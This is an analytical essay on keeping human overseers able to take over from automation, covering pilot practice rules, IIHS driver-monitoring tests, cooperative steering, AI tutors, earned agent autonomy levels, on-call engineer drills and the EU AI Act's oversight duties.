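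### Required practice for pilots

US airline pilots must keep up a minimum of practice. Under *Pilot qualification*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, they can serve on a flight only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, either in that type of aircraft or in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more takeoffs and landings, including one takeoff with a simulated engine failure. A check pilot must supervise them and certify that they are proficient.

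The rule counters skill decay and is easy for pilots to meet. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely renew their landings in a simulator. But the rule counts only takeoffs and landings, so a pilot can meet it without navigating by radio beacon or handling a misleading instrument. The Boeing 747 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues flew often enough that most of them presumably met the rule, and nearly all still made navigation errors.

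The FAA has tried to cover more of these skills through training and advice. Its *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) put more emphasis on manual handling in airlines' required training and added stall recovery. *Flightpath Management* (2022) is voluntary guidance that follows two shorter alerts, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) and *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). The FAA wants airlines to encourage hand flying on ordinary flights, occasionally including a whole departure and arrival. It also wants pilots to practise with different parts of the automation switched off. A pilot flying without the flight director and the moving map has to work out where the aircraft is and which way to steer, the mental work that Casner's pilots struggled with most.

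The captain decides when to fly by hand, based on factors such as the weather, the traffic and how tired the crew is. The FAA advises airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The caution about quotas is reasonable because nobody knows how many hand-flown approaches are enough, although Ebbatson's pilots flew better if they had flown more of them in the past month. However, the regulation requiring three landings in 90 days also sets a quota, and it gives no reason for either number.

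The weakness of leaving the decision to the captain is that a pilot whose hand flying has become rusty has the most reason to leave the autopilot on. Leonidov notes that current rules don't specifically require manual practice more often than the annual proficiency check. When the FAA planned its *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) to find out how airlines had applied the 2017 alert, it expected pilots to get fewer chances to practise in future.

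The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. In Casner's study, pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in refresher courses did no better than the others on unfamiliar ones. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure skill at anything else. It suggests adding less familiar tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

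A simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots gives limited support to varied practice. All the pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a largely unfamiliar aircraft. Half knew what would fail and repeated each failure several times in a row. The other half knew only that something would go wrong, and the type, side and timing of the failure kept changing. These pilots took longer to identify the failures during practice but did better in a surprise test that combined an engine failure with a rudder failure. However, the groups did not differ significantly when the airspeed reading became false, a problem neither had practised. Varied practice may therefore help people with new versions of problems they have trained for but do little for other kinds of problems. The groups were small, and the benefit may fade, since the test came in the same session as the training.

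If the online shop copied the landing rule, its engineer would have to fix three bugs by hand every quarter, and she would probably pick easy ones. Fixing faults that a colleague planted would be better practice because she couldn't choose them, but it would take more of everyone's time.

### Cars that check on the driver

For drivers, disengagement is the more urgent failure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates how well Level 2 systems detect inattention and respond to it. In the test procedure in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), staff cover the camera that watches the driver, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, and strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel. A test driver also looks away from the road while holding a foam block the size of a phone. To get full marks, the car has to respond on the following schedule.

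| Time since the driver disengaged | What the car must have done | Distance covered at 70 mph |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10 seconds | Started two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message | About 310 metres |
| 20 seconds | Added a third kind of alert or begun an emergency slowdown | About 630 metres |
| 35 seconds | Begun an emergency slowdown, whatever alerts it has given | About 1,100 metres |

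If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

The best of the 14 systems in the first round, Lexus's Teammate, gave two kinds of alert after four seconds and began to slow down after 16. It was the only one rated "acceptable." Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds, and three never took any emergency action. But each category had at least one system that did well, so IIHS believes that manufacturers could fix the problems quickly, in some cases with a software update.

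With these times, the alerts catch only long lapses. A car can meet the standard and still travel 310 metres before it warns a driver who is looking at a phone. The standard also doesn't test what happens when a driver briefly glances back at the road, because the test driver looks away continuously. The NTSB found that any brief glance ahead could reset the timer in Ford's BlueCruise, the system in the two fatal crashes it investigated. BlueCruise nevertheless met all the standard's requirements for attention reminders, although its overall rating was poor.

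A good rating therefore shows that a car warns promptly, but not that the warnings keep people attentive. The month-long Tesla trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, because drivers responded to the reminders faster over time but also looked away more around the time of each reminder. If cars recorded when the automation was on, researchers could test the warnings' effect by comparing crash rates in the same model before and after an update that made the warnings stricter.

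Better monitoring has little effect on the other two failures. A lockout makes the driver drive manually, but only until the trip ends. Drivers also have to accept a camera pointed at their face and alerts that sometimes go off when they are paying attention.

### Sharing the steering

Some cars keep their drivers involved by letting them steer while the automation is on. With *cooperative steering*, a driver can move to one side of the lane, for example to leave more room beside a lorry, and lane centring stays on. In other cars, the same movement switches it off. IIHS gives those cars a lower score because it believes they discourage drivers from physically taking part in driving.

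IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In two of the videos, the car was about to pass a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. The table shows how Ford and Nissan owners' answers differed from those of GM and Tesla owners.

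| Scene | Said they would steer to one side | Said they would keep their hands off the wheel |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Empty road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Trailer holding steady on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Trailer weaving in and out of its lane | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences. If half of the GM and Tesla owners had said they would stay hands-off beside the steady trailer, "40% less likely" would mean that 30% of the others said so.

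The survey can't show that cooperative steering caused the difference, because the owners chose their own cars. People who like to keep their hands on the wheel may prefer certain brands, and the companies advertise their systems differently. In IIHS's earlier survey, Super Cruise users were far more likely than ProPILOT Assist users to be comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Such a difference in attitudes could produce the same answers even if the steering had no effect. Hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the result, because each pair of companies included one system that allowed it and one that didn't. But with only two companies on each side, any other difference between them could. The survey also asked people what they would do after watching a video, which may not match what they actually do.

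Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer when they have to keep switching the system back on. This is plausible, but most owners believed their system stayed on when they steered, even if it didn't. Drivers who haven't noticed the system switching off are unlikely to be annoyed by it, though they could still have got into the habit of not steering without thinking about why. Researchers could test this explanation by lending people otherwise identical cars and choosing at random which ones allow cooperative steering.

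That widespread mistake is also dangerous. A Tesla owner who nudges the wheel and then lets go may think the car is still steering, much as the Asiana captain thought the autothrottle was still controlling his speed. GM's system can switch itself back on, but only after the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay.

Cooperative steering mainly addresses disengagement rather than loss of skill, since small corrections within a lane give drivers little practice for an emergency. It also adds almost no burden for the driver and takes away no options, so manufacturers have good reason to adopt it before anyone has proved that it works. A coding agent could similarly continue with its plan after the user edits a file, instead of making her choose between doing the whole task herself and doing none of it.

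### Assistants that teach or hold back answers

An assistant can reduce missed learning by leaving the user part of the problem to solve. The best-known evidence is the high-school mathematics trial mentioned earlier, by Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues. Nearly 1,000 students practised without AI, with a chatbot that could supply answers, or with an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem themselves. According to Tsipursky's summary in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026), practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it, while the tutor group did about as well as those students.

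The tutor therefore seems to have prevented the harm without teaching more than ordinary practice did. A school that judged the tutor by the practice scores would have expected a large improvement.

Tsipursky suggests that people learn less from copying a finished answer than from revising the AI's advice, seeing what happens and then facing a similar case, as the customer-service staff did. He presents this as a hypothesis, since none of the studies he describes tested it directly.

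Sankaranarayanan's result is the most relevant for programmers. People who had built software with a guided AI were about half as likely to fail at maintaining it alone as those whose AI was unrestricted. Some guided tools make learners attempt a problem before they see the AI's code, or explain the code before they can accept it. These checks interrupt every task, and a professional with a deadline might soon switch them off.

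In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) propose a less intrusive design, a prototype called SHIELD that runs beside Claude Code in the developer's code editor. Whenever the coding agent changes something, it records its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares the ideas behind the change with a map of what the developer already knows. If an idea looks unfamiliar and worth learning, SHIELD queues a question for the developer to answer whenever she likes. A weak answer leads to a short lesson and another question, and her answers update the map.

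In the paper's example, a coding agent changes how a program retries failed messages from a payment system. The program now waits longer after each failure and varies the wait at random, so many retries don't arrive at once. SHIELD then prompts the developer to explain the main idea. If the shop's engineer had answered a question like this in March, she would have had one more possible cause to consider when orders began to fail in June.

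Nobody has yet shown that SHIELD improves learning. Coworkers of Mehra and colleagues at the consultancy Accenture liked the demonstrations they saw, but the team hasn't yet run user studies. SHIELD's first map of a developer's knowledge assumes that she understands every idea in code she wrote herself, which may no longer be true if her skills have decayed. SHIELD also relies on the agent's account of its work, so if that account is wrong about how payments pass through the service, the lesson may teach the same error. A convincing AI can mislead even skilled people. In a study that Tsipursky describes, 758 knowledge workers did consulting tasks, and on a problem chosen to be too hard for the AI, those who used it were 19% less likely to reach the right answer.

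The queue may be SHIELD's biggest weakness. Mehra and colleagues want the developer to choose when to answer its questions, which keeps the burden low but lets her ignore them altogether. Answering questions about a repair also gives her no practice at finding a fault, so SHIELD is better suited to addressing missed learning than skill decay.

### Levels that the agent, or the user, has to earn

A user can also set a different autonomy level for each kind of task. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent starts at the lowest level in every skill and moves up only on evidence. At first it watches a professional at work. It then writes drafts that she reviews in full, and later produces work that takes effect once she approves it. At the top level it acts alone, and she steps in only for exceptions. An agent at the shop might therefore install updates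 alone but still need approval to change how the service handles payments.

Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of the agent's recent outputs that the professional had to correct. At each promotion after the first, the rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the system can reliably score quality automatically, enough of the outputs must also pass that test. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too high or the agent meets work too unlike what it has seen before.

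Suppose the limit is 10% and each batch contains 50 outputs. If the professional corrects 12, 10, 7 and 4 outputs in four successive batches, the correction rate falls from 24% to 8%, and the agent qualifies. Oddly, an agent that never needed a correction would never qualify under this formula, because it could not improve on its record.

Weber and Taneja, who work for the AI company Pheo, ran only a small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and an AI model grading the answers. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957, out of 1, once the system had learned a professional's methods. The pilot did not test whether the rules promote and demote agents at the right time.

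A more serious problem is that the correction rate depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. Apart from needless corrections, it equals the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose 10% of the agent's outputs contain an error, and the limit for promotion is 5%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors corrects 8% of the outputs, so the agent isn't promoted. If her skill or attention declines until she catches only 30%, she corrects 3%, and the agent qualifies for promotion without having improved. Promotion then gives her even less practice. Automatic demotion may not help, because it relies partly on the same corrections.

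Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors. If she catches 6 of 20 planted errors, her employer can estimate that she catches about 30% of real ones, so a correction rate of 3% would imply an error rate of around 10%. But taking over requires more than spotting errors in finished work, because she may reject a bad repair and still be unable to find the fault.

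#### A matching test for the user

A matching test would measure, one at a time, the skills the user needs to take over from the agent. For fault-finding, the shop could plant ten faults each quarter in a copy of the payment service and give the engineer up to an hour for each, with the agent off. Some faults should be of kinds she has never seen, and some should set off no alarm, so that she has to notice them herself. The agent would then have to ask before repairing faults unless its own record was good enough and she had solved at least seven of the ten.

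Even a test of ten faults measures skill only roughly. An engineer who solves 80% of these faults in the long run would pass about 88% of the time, while one who solves only half would pass about 17% of the time. With five faults and a pass mark of four, the figures would be about 74% and 19%. The longer test would take at most ten hours a quarter, around 2% of a full-time job, and those hours would also count as practice.

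If she fails, it would make more sense to lower the agent's level of autonomy than to switch it off, which would leave someone who had just failed at finding faults to find them alone. At the lower level, she would do the diagnosis in routine work while the agent gives hints and checks her answer, until she passes again. The lower level should not apply during an outage, when the shop needs the agent's full help.

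Airlines already use a crude version of such a test. A pilot who hasn't made three landings recently enough can't fly passengers until a check pilot certifies that the pilot is proficient. A car's lockout is similar, but it tests only the driver's attention and withdraws the automation for one drive.

### The charge of paternalism

Many of these remedies can look like paternalism, which means limiting people's choices for their own good. An experienced engineer may reasonably resent having to prove every quarter that she can work without a tool she never plans to stop using. People are also sometimes right to let a skill lapse.

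The charge of paternalism is weakest where failures harm other people. When Ford's system didn't stop for the Honda in San Antonio, the person who died was in the Honda. A lockout after 35 seconds of ignored warnings protects other road users as well as the driver, so it isn't purely paternalistic. A shop can require its engineer to stay able to take over, since the shop and its customers bear most of the loss if she can't. But it should pay for the hours she spends practising. Somebody building a game for fun puts no one else at risk, so the AI tool's designer has little reason to do more than tell her what she might be missing.

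Defaults leave people the most choice because users can change them at any time. They are also hard to avoid, since every product has to start at some level of autonomy. But a cautious default won't necessarily protect skills. Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, requires people to approve the agent's work but not to write code themselves. A default meant to preserve skill would have to leave some of the work to the user, which is easier to justify in a product for learners than in one for professionals.

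Reminders take away a little more freedom because they interrupt users. People can also learn to satisfy them without paying attention. Limits take away the most freedom, but a limit that depends on behaviour burdens careful users much less than a ban or a quota would. In the Tesla trial, one driver accounted for most of the Autopilot lockouts, and the other 13 were locked out only four times in total in a month of driving.

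Limits also fail if people refuse to accept them. Many developers declined to join METR's follow-up study rather than work without AI, and many Claude Code users chose bypass mode when the program still required frequent approvals by default. A company that makes its agent too demanding may lose users to a competitor whose agent requires no practice.

The chess players are the hardest case for relying on informed choice, because they knew that asking for help would hold back their learning and still asked for it more and more often. Some may have wanted to stop but found it difficult, while others may have preferred easier games. A designer can't tell which, but can let people commit to limits in advance. For example, the engineer could set her agent to leave her one bug a week, with a day's delay before she can undo the setting. She would still be making the choice, but ahead of time rather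 than when the agent could finish the job in ten minutes. None of the trials described here tested limits that users set for themselves.

For people whose job includes taking over, the least restrictive requirement is probably one about results. The FAA says that each pilot must be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, but it lets the captain decide when to practise. The shop could likewise require its engineer to pass the fault-finding test and let her choose her own settings and practice. This requires a good test, since a familiar one would measure only how well she had prepared for it. Her scores would be useful even if the shop never enforced a limit, because an engineer who learns that she found two of ten planted faults may decide to do more of the work by hand.

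## Designing oversight roles around skills people can keep

A poor test score may persuade an engineer to practise more, but her job may not leave her time to. Her employer decides how many services she looks after, how many changes she must approve in a day and whether a colleague can help. An employer who wants engineers to be able to take over therefore has to design the oversight role as well as the autonomy setting.

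### What people do when they supervise a coding agent

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual coding agents for about 40 minutes, each on a task from their own project. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. In the resulting framework, a developer plans the work, then either monitors the agent or waits. When the agent finishes, she reviews the result. If something is wrong, she prompts the agent again or fixes it by hand. She may also update the instruction files that guide the agent next time.

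The researchers then looked at how developers discuss this work on Reddit. In 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about the stages of supervision. Of these, 366 were about reviewing, 73 about monitoring and only 40 about fixing things by hand. People don't write about their work in proportion to the time it takes, so the counts are only a rough guide to how developers spend their time.

Even the fixes that developers make by hand mostly prepare them poorly for a takeover. Developers tended to step in when a change was simple, or quicker to make than to explain. When there was a real bug, one developer just told the agent about it, and the agent usually fixed it. That is sensible in routine work, but it leaves the diagnosis to the agent.

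The way supervisors learn has changed too. In Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, the cycle ends with the supervisor learning from what happened. The developers often wrote the lesson into a file for the agent instead, so the agent can avoid the mistake next time even if the developer forgets it.

Some developers deliberately protect their understanding of the code. One still wrote the hardest architectural parts, and another periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head." Park and colleagues leave the effects on skill to future research, so how well such habits work is still unknown. But an employer could make them part of the job and set aside time for them.

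### Which jobs exercise the skills they need

How much an employer has to add depends on the kind of overseer.

| What the overseer does | Skill needed most | Does the job exercise it? | What to add |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Works alongside the agent | Doing the task, and judging the agent's share of it | Yes, for the parts the person keeps | Rotation of those parts |
| Approves steps | Recognising a bad step and foreseeing its effects | Only if bad steps are common enough | Fewer requests, some of them deliberately bad |
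| Watches | Noticing a fault that sets off no alarm, then stopping the system | Very little | Independent alarms, short watches and stopping drills |
| Steps in after a failure | All four steps of a takeover, under time pressure | No | Regular fault-finding, realistic drills and briefings on recent changes |

Someone who works alongside an agent needs the least extra practice, but she can still lose skills she doesn't use. If she always writes the checkout page and leaves the database to the agent, she won't be much help when the database fails. Swapping parts every few weeks would slow the work a little but keep her in practice at both.

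Suppose an approver sees 50 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one only about once a month, too rarely to keep her alert or teach her much. Planting one simulated dangerous request a week would give her about five times as many to catch.

It also matters who decides when the approver reviews the agent's work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where it pauses when it judges that it needs help. An approver who relies on escalation alone never sees the cases where the agent is confident and wrong, which are the ones she most needs to recognise. A few fixed checkpoints at consequential steps would show her some of these.

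Continuous watching is the hardest oversight role to make workable. Bainbridge doubted that people could do it for long, and the developers in the study often didn't try. While the agent ran, some planned the next task, and one mentioned watching YouTube. For coding agents, relying on alarms and a proper review afterwards is more realistic than requiring someone to watch continuously, but a Level 2 driver has to watch the road the whole time.

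The person who steps in after a failure needs the most skill but gets the least practice on the job. The online shop's engineer has this role whenever she is on call.

### The on-call engineer, worked through

Suppose a person working entirely by hand would need eight hours a week to find the faults in the payment service, including the planted ones. All the numbers here are invented, but they show how the parts of the role fit together.

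The shop sets her a practice quota of two hours a week, or 26 hours a quarter. She spends ten of those hours on drills with planted faults and 16 on real bugs, which the shop picks at random. Diagnosis is the skill she most needs to keep, so she has to name the cause before she can switch the agent on. The agent may then write the fix.

Two hours is a quarter of the fault-finding, just above the 23% she needed in the earlier model of practice and skill. The drills alone would come to about 10%, and at the same rates her skill would settle at about 0.35, below the 0.6 she needs. If a company runs drills every quarter but lets the agent do everything in between, the drills might therefore reveal that its engineers are getting worse but not prevent it.

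The drills follow the test described earlier, with ten faults a quarter and a pass mark of seven. At least two faults should set off no alarm. In at least three, the agent should already have tried several wrong repairs, so that she also has to work out what it changed. A colleague records which step of the takeover went wrong each time. If she misses the silent faults, the shop probably needs better alarms. If she notices them but can't explain them, she needs more practice working on bugs by hand.

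She should practice stopping the agent and restoring the previous version in a separate monthly drill. The pass mark should be stricter, requiring her to succeed every time within five minutes, because this skill is easy to keep.

If she scores below seven, the shop caps the agent's autonomy level. Safin and Balta point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it, so the cap can be much tighter for some actions than for others.

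| What the agent wants to do | If she has passed | If she has missed the pass mark |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Restart a crashed program or return to the previous version | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Change how the service handles payments | Acts alone once the change passes its tests | Waits until she has diagnosed the fault and a qualified colleague has approved the repair |
| Refund customers or alter stored orders | Waits for her approval | Waits for a qualified colleague's approval |

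Without the colleague, the cap would leave more decisions to the person who had just failed the test. During an outage, the colleague joins the call, and the agent still helps diagnose the problem and prepares repairs.

The shop should allow only one retest a quarter, because someone who can solve half of such faults has about a 17% chance of passing on one attempt but a 43% chance of passing at least once in three. It should also keep the scores out of decisions about pay, or employees will have a reason to study for the test instead of practising.

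Finally, the shop needs a fallback that works even if nobody can take over. A separate program, which the agent has no permission to change, counts the orders customers place and the orders that reach the warehouse. If ten go missing, the program restricts the agent to read-only access and switches the shop to a simpler checkout, which saves each order to a file and tells customers that the shop will take payment later. With 200 orders an hour and one in fifty disappearing, it would switch after about two and a half hours.

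Some customers will give up, and someone still has to repair the main service, but that person now has a day instead of minutes. The fallback makes the payment service more like Bainbridge's plants that could safely shut themselves down. The shop should switch to it briefly every month, at a quiet hour, to check that it still works.

A good fallback also weakens the case for the quota. In the earlier example, practice saved 2.5 hours a week because a serious failure took up 500 hours. If the fallback cuts that to 100 hours, practice takes two hours a week and saves only half an hour. The quota then saves time overall only if it also helps with failures that the fallback doesn't cover, such as charging customers twice, or if failures are more common than in the example.

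### Whether anyone will still be able to take over

A sceptic could go further and say that the shop would be training its engineer for takeovers that soon won't be possible. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continued for a year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

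Nobody can redo 27 hours of work during an outage. An engineer who practises two hours a week may also be so much slower than the agent that it is better to call in a second agent, even after the first has failed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that people can make the result worse when the information is too complex for them to follow. On this view, required practice takes up the engineer's time and benefits the shop very little.

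The objection is strong, but the 27-hour figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and it covers only tasks whose answers researchers can check. METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Choosing between two risky repairs while customers wait looks more like a judgement task, at least until the repair has worked or failed.

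The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would give a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is longer than most outages, so a person usually still couldn't redo the agent's work during one.

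Figures from inside AI companies are better evidence that agents still need people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, and that people remained involved even as AI automated parts of it. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that, as of September, AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, but only 11.9% of proposed changes counted as fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the agent or rewrite important parts.

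That 88% shows that people were directing the AI, but not how often they took over or whether they could have. A change counted as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so many of the others may have needed only a few more prompts. The share may also fall quickly. By late November, DeepMind's chief was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

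The two sets of figures are compatible because benchmark tasks have clear goals and ordinary work often doesn't. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark results were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's.

The objection is right about one kind of takeover, since it no longer makes sense to expect an engineer to redo everything the agent did. But she may still be able to find the one assumption the agent got wrong, or see that it is repairing the wrong part of the service, and then hand most of the work back. This is why the quota lets the agent write the repair once she has named the cause.

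The shop can test whether this is still true. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts tasks alone and then with increasing help until it succeeds often enough. The shop could give its planted faults to the agent alone, and to the agent and the engineer together. If she no longer improved the result over a year of drills, including on faults that the agent had caused, the shop could drop the requirement. It would need to pool about 40 faults to conclude this, since ten would reveal only a large difference.

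### Cheaper ways to stay safe

The shop could ask its engineer to keep only the skill of stopping the agent and restoring an earlier version. Keeping that skill takes minutes a month and would have been enough for many of the agent's mistakes, provided somebody noticed them quickly. This approach works badly for faults that build up slowly and unnoticed. If the agent has been losing one order in fifty for three weeks, restoring the version from three weeks ago removes every good change made since and doesn't recover the lost orders. It also doesn't help when the cause is outside the code, such as a change at the payment provider. Being able to stop the agent and restore an earlier version is a sensible minimum for everyone on call, and probably sufficient where failures are minor and obvious.

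A larger company could keep a small group of experts in practice and let everyone else's skills decline. Suppose it has 12 services, each with its own on-call engineer practising two hours a week, for a total of 24 hours. Three experts practising four hours a week each would need only 12 hours in total. Each expert would get twice as much practice as each on-call engineer did, and would see a wider range of faults.

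They would lack knowledge of each program, including what its agent changed last week. The on-call engineers would have to supply that, so they would still need to read the agent's summaries and know how the service fits together. The group could also be too small if several services fail at once, which may happen if all 12 use the same agent and a bad update makes it malfunction. A group can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should, as the Finnish accountants found when the colleague who kept their knowledge current left.

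AI can also help people check AI's work. Developers in Park and colleagues' study had models from different companies review each other's code, or ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. One connected two agents through a relay that froze and alerted the developer when anything looked odd.

Suppose that ten in every hundred changes contain an error, an AI reviewer catches eight of them, and the engineer catches 30% of whatever reaches her. Together they miss 1.4 errors, while she alone would miss seven. The gain is smaller if she and the AI tend to miss the same errors. AI review makes the service safer, but only two errors per hundred changes now reach her instead of ten, so she gets less practice at spotting them. The employer should therefore not assume that she is still a second line of defence, and the arrangement is a good one if it adds planted errors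 for her to find.

For a company with a single service, keeping one engineer's skills in practice costs little more than any of these options, and she can also use AI review. For a company with dozens of services, the expert group looks better if it has at least three or four people and everyone else can stop an agent and undo its changes.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Employers in the European Union may have less freedom to choose among these arrangements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets oversight requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. An agent that maintains a shop's payment code probably falls outside that class.

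Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that role.

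Of the four steps in a takeover, these duties cover noticing, part of diagnosing, and the decision to override or stop. They don't require anyone to be able to do the work without the system. That is defensible for a system that screens job applications, since a company can pause hiring for a week, but it leaves a bigger gap where the work has to continue, as in a hospital.

The Act also doesn't specify how, or how often, an organisation should check competence. An employer could train someone once and let the skill decay for years. "Necessary competence" could reasonably mean the person's current competence, in which case a regular unassisted test would be good evidence of it. "Authority" may matter as much in practice. An engineer who has to phone a manager before stopping the agent lacks that authority, even if she does well on the test.

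### Who should set the level

People should normally make the choices whose risks they bear. The on-call engineer bears little of the risk, so her employer should set the maximum level of AI autonomy, and she should choose freely up to that limit. She should be able to lower the level at any time without asking, since she may be the first to see that something is wrong. Raising it above the limit should require a second person.

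Employers can choose that ceiling using Zheng and colleagues' rule that an agent shouldn't have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. Their process also lets the organisation lower the level later without reassessing what the agent can do. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the organisation has to redesign the application before using it.

An employer may, however, set the level too high, especially if its managers expect to leave before the losses show. When a shop loses orders, its customers can put some pressure on it by going elsewhere. But the driver of a stopped car can't influence the automation in the car behind that way, and a patient seldom knows which system a hospital uses. Where failures can badly hurt people who had no say, a regulator should set at least a minimum standard.

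Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may run in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would test the agent. A new tool or environment would require renewal, but small updates could go through a faster check. Because agents change every few months, even the faster check could become a bottleneck.

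As proposed, the certificate covers the agent and its environment but not the person overseeing it. Two hospitals would therefore get the same autonomy ceiling even if only one had staff who could work without the system. Aviation regulators already license pilots as well as certifying aircraft. For other high-stakes work, a regulator could set the ceiling for the agent and its overseer together. An organisation could then use a higher level only if its overseers had recently passed a test without AI assistance, or if the organisation had shown that its fallback works without them.
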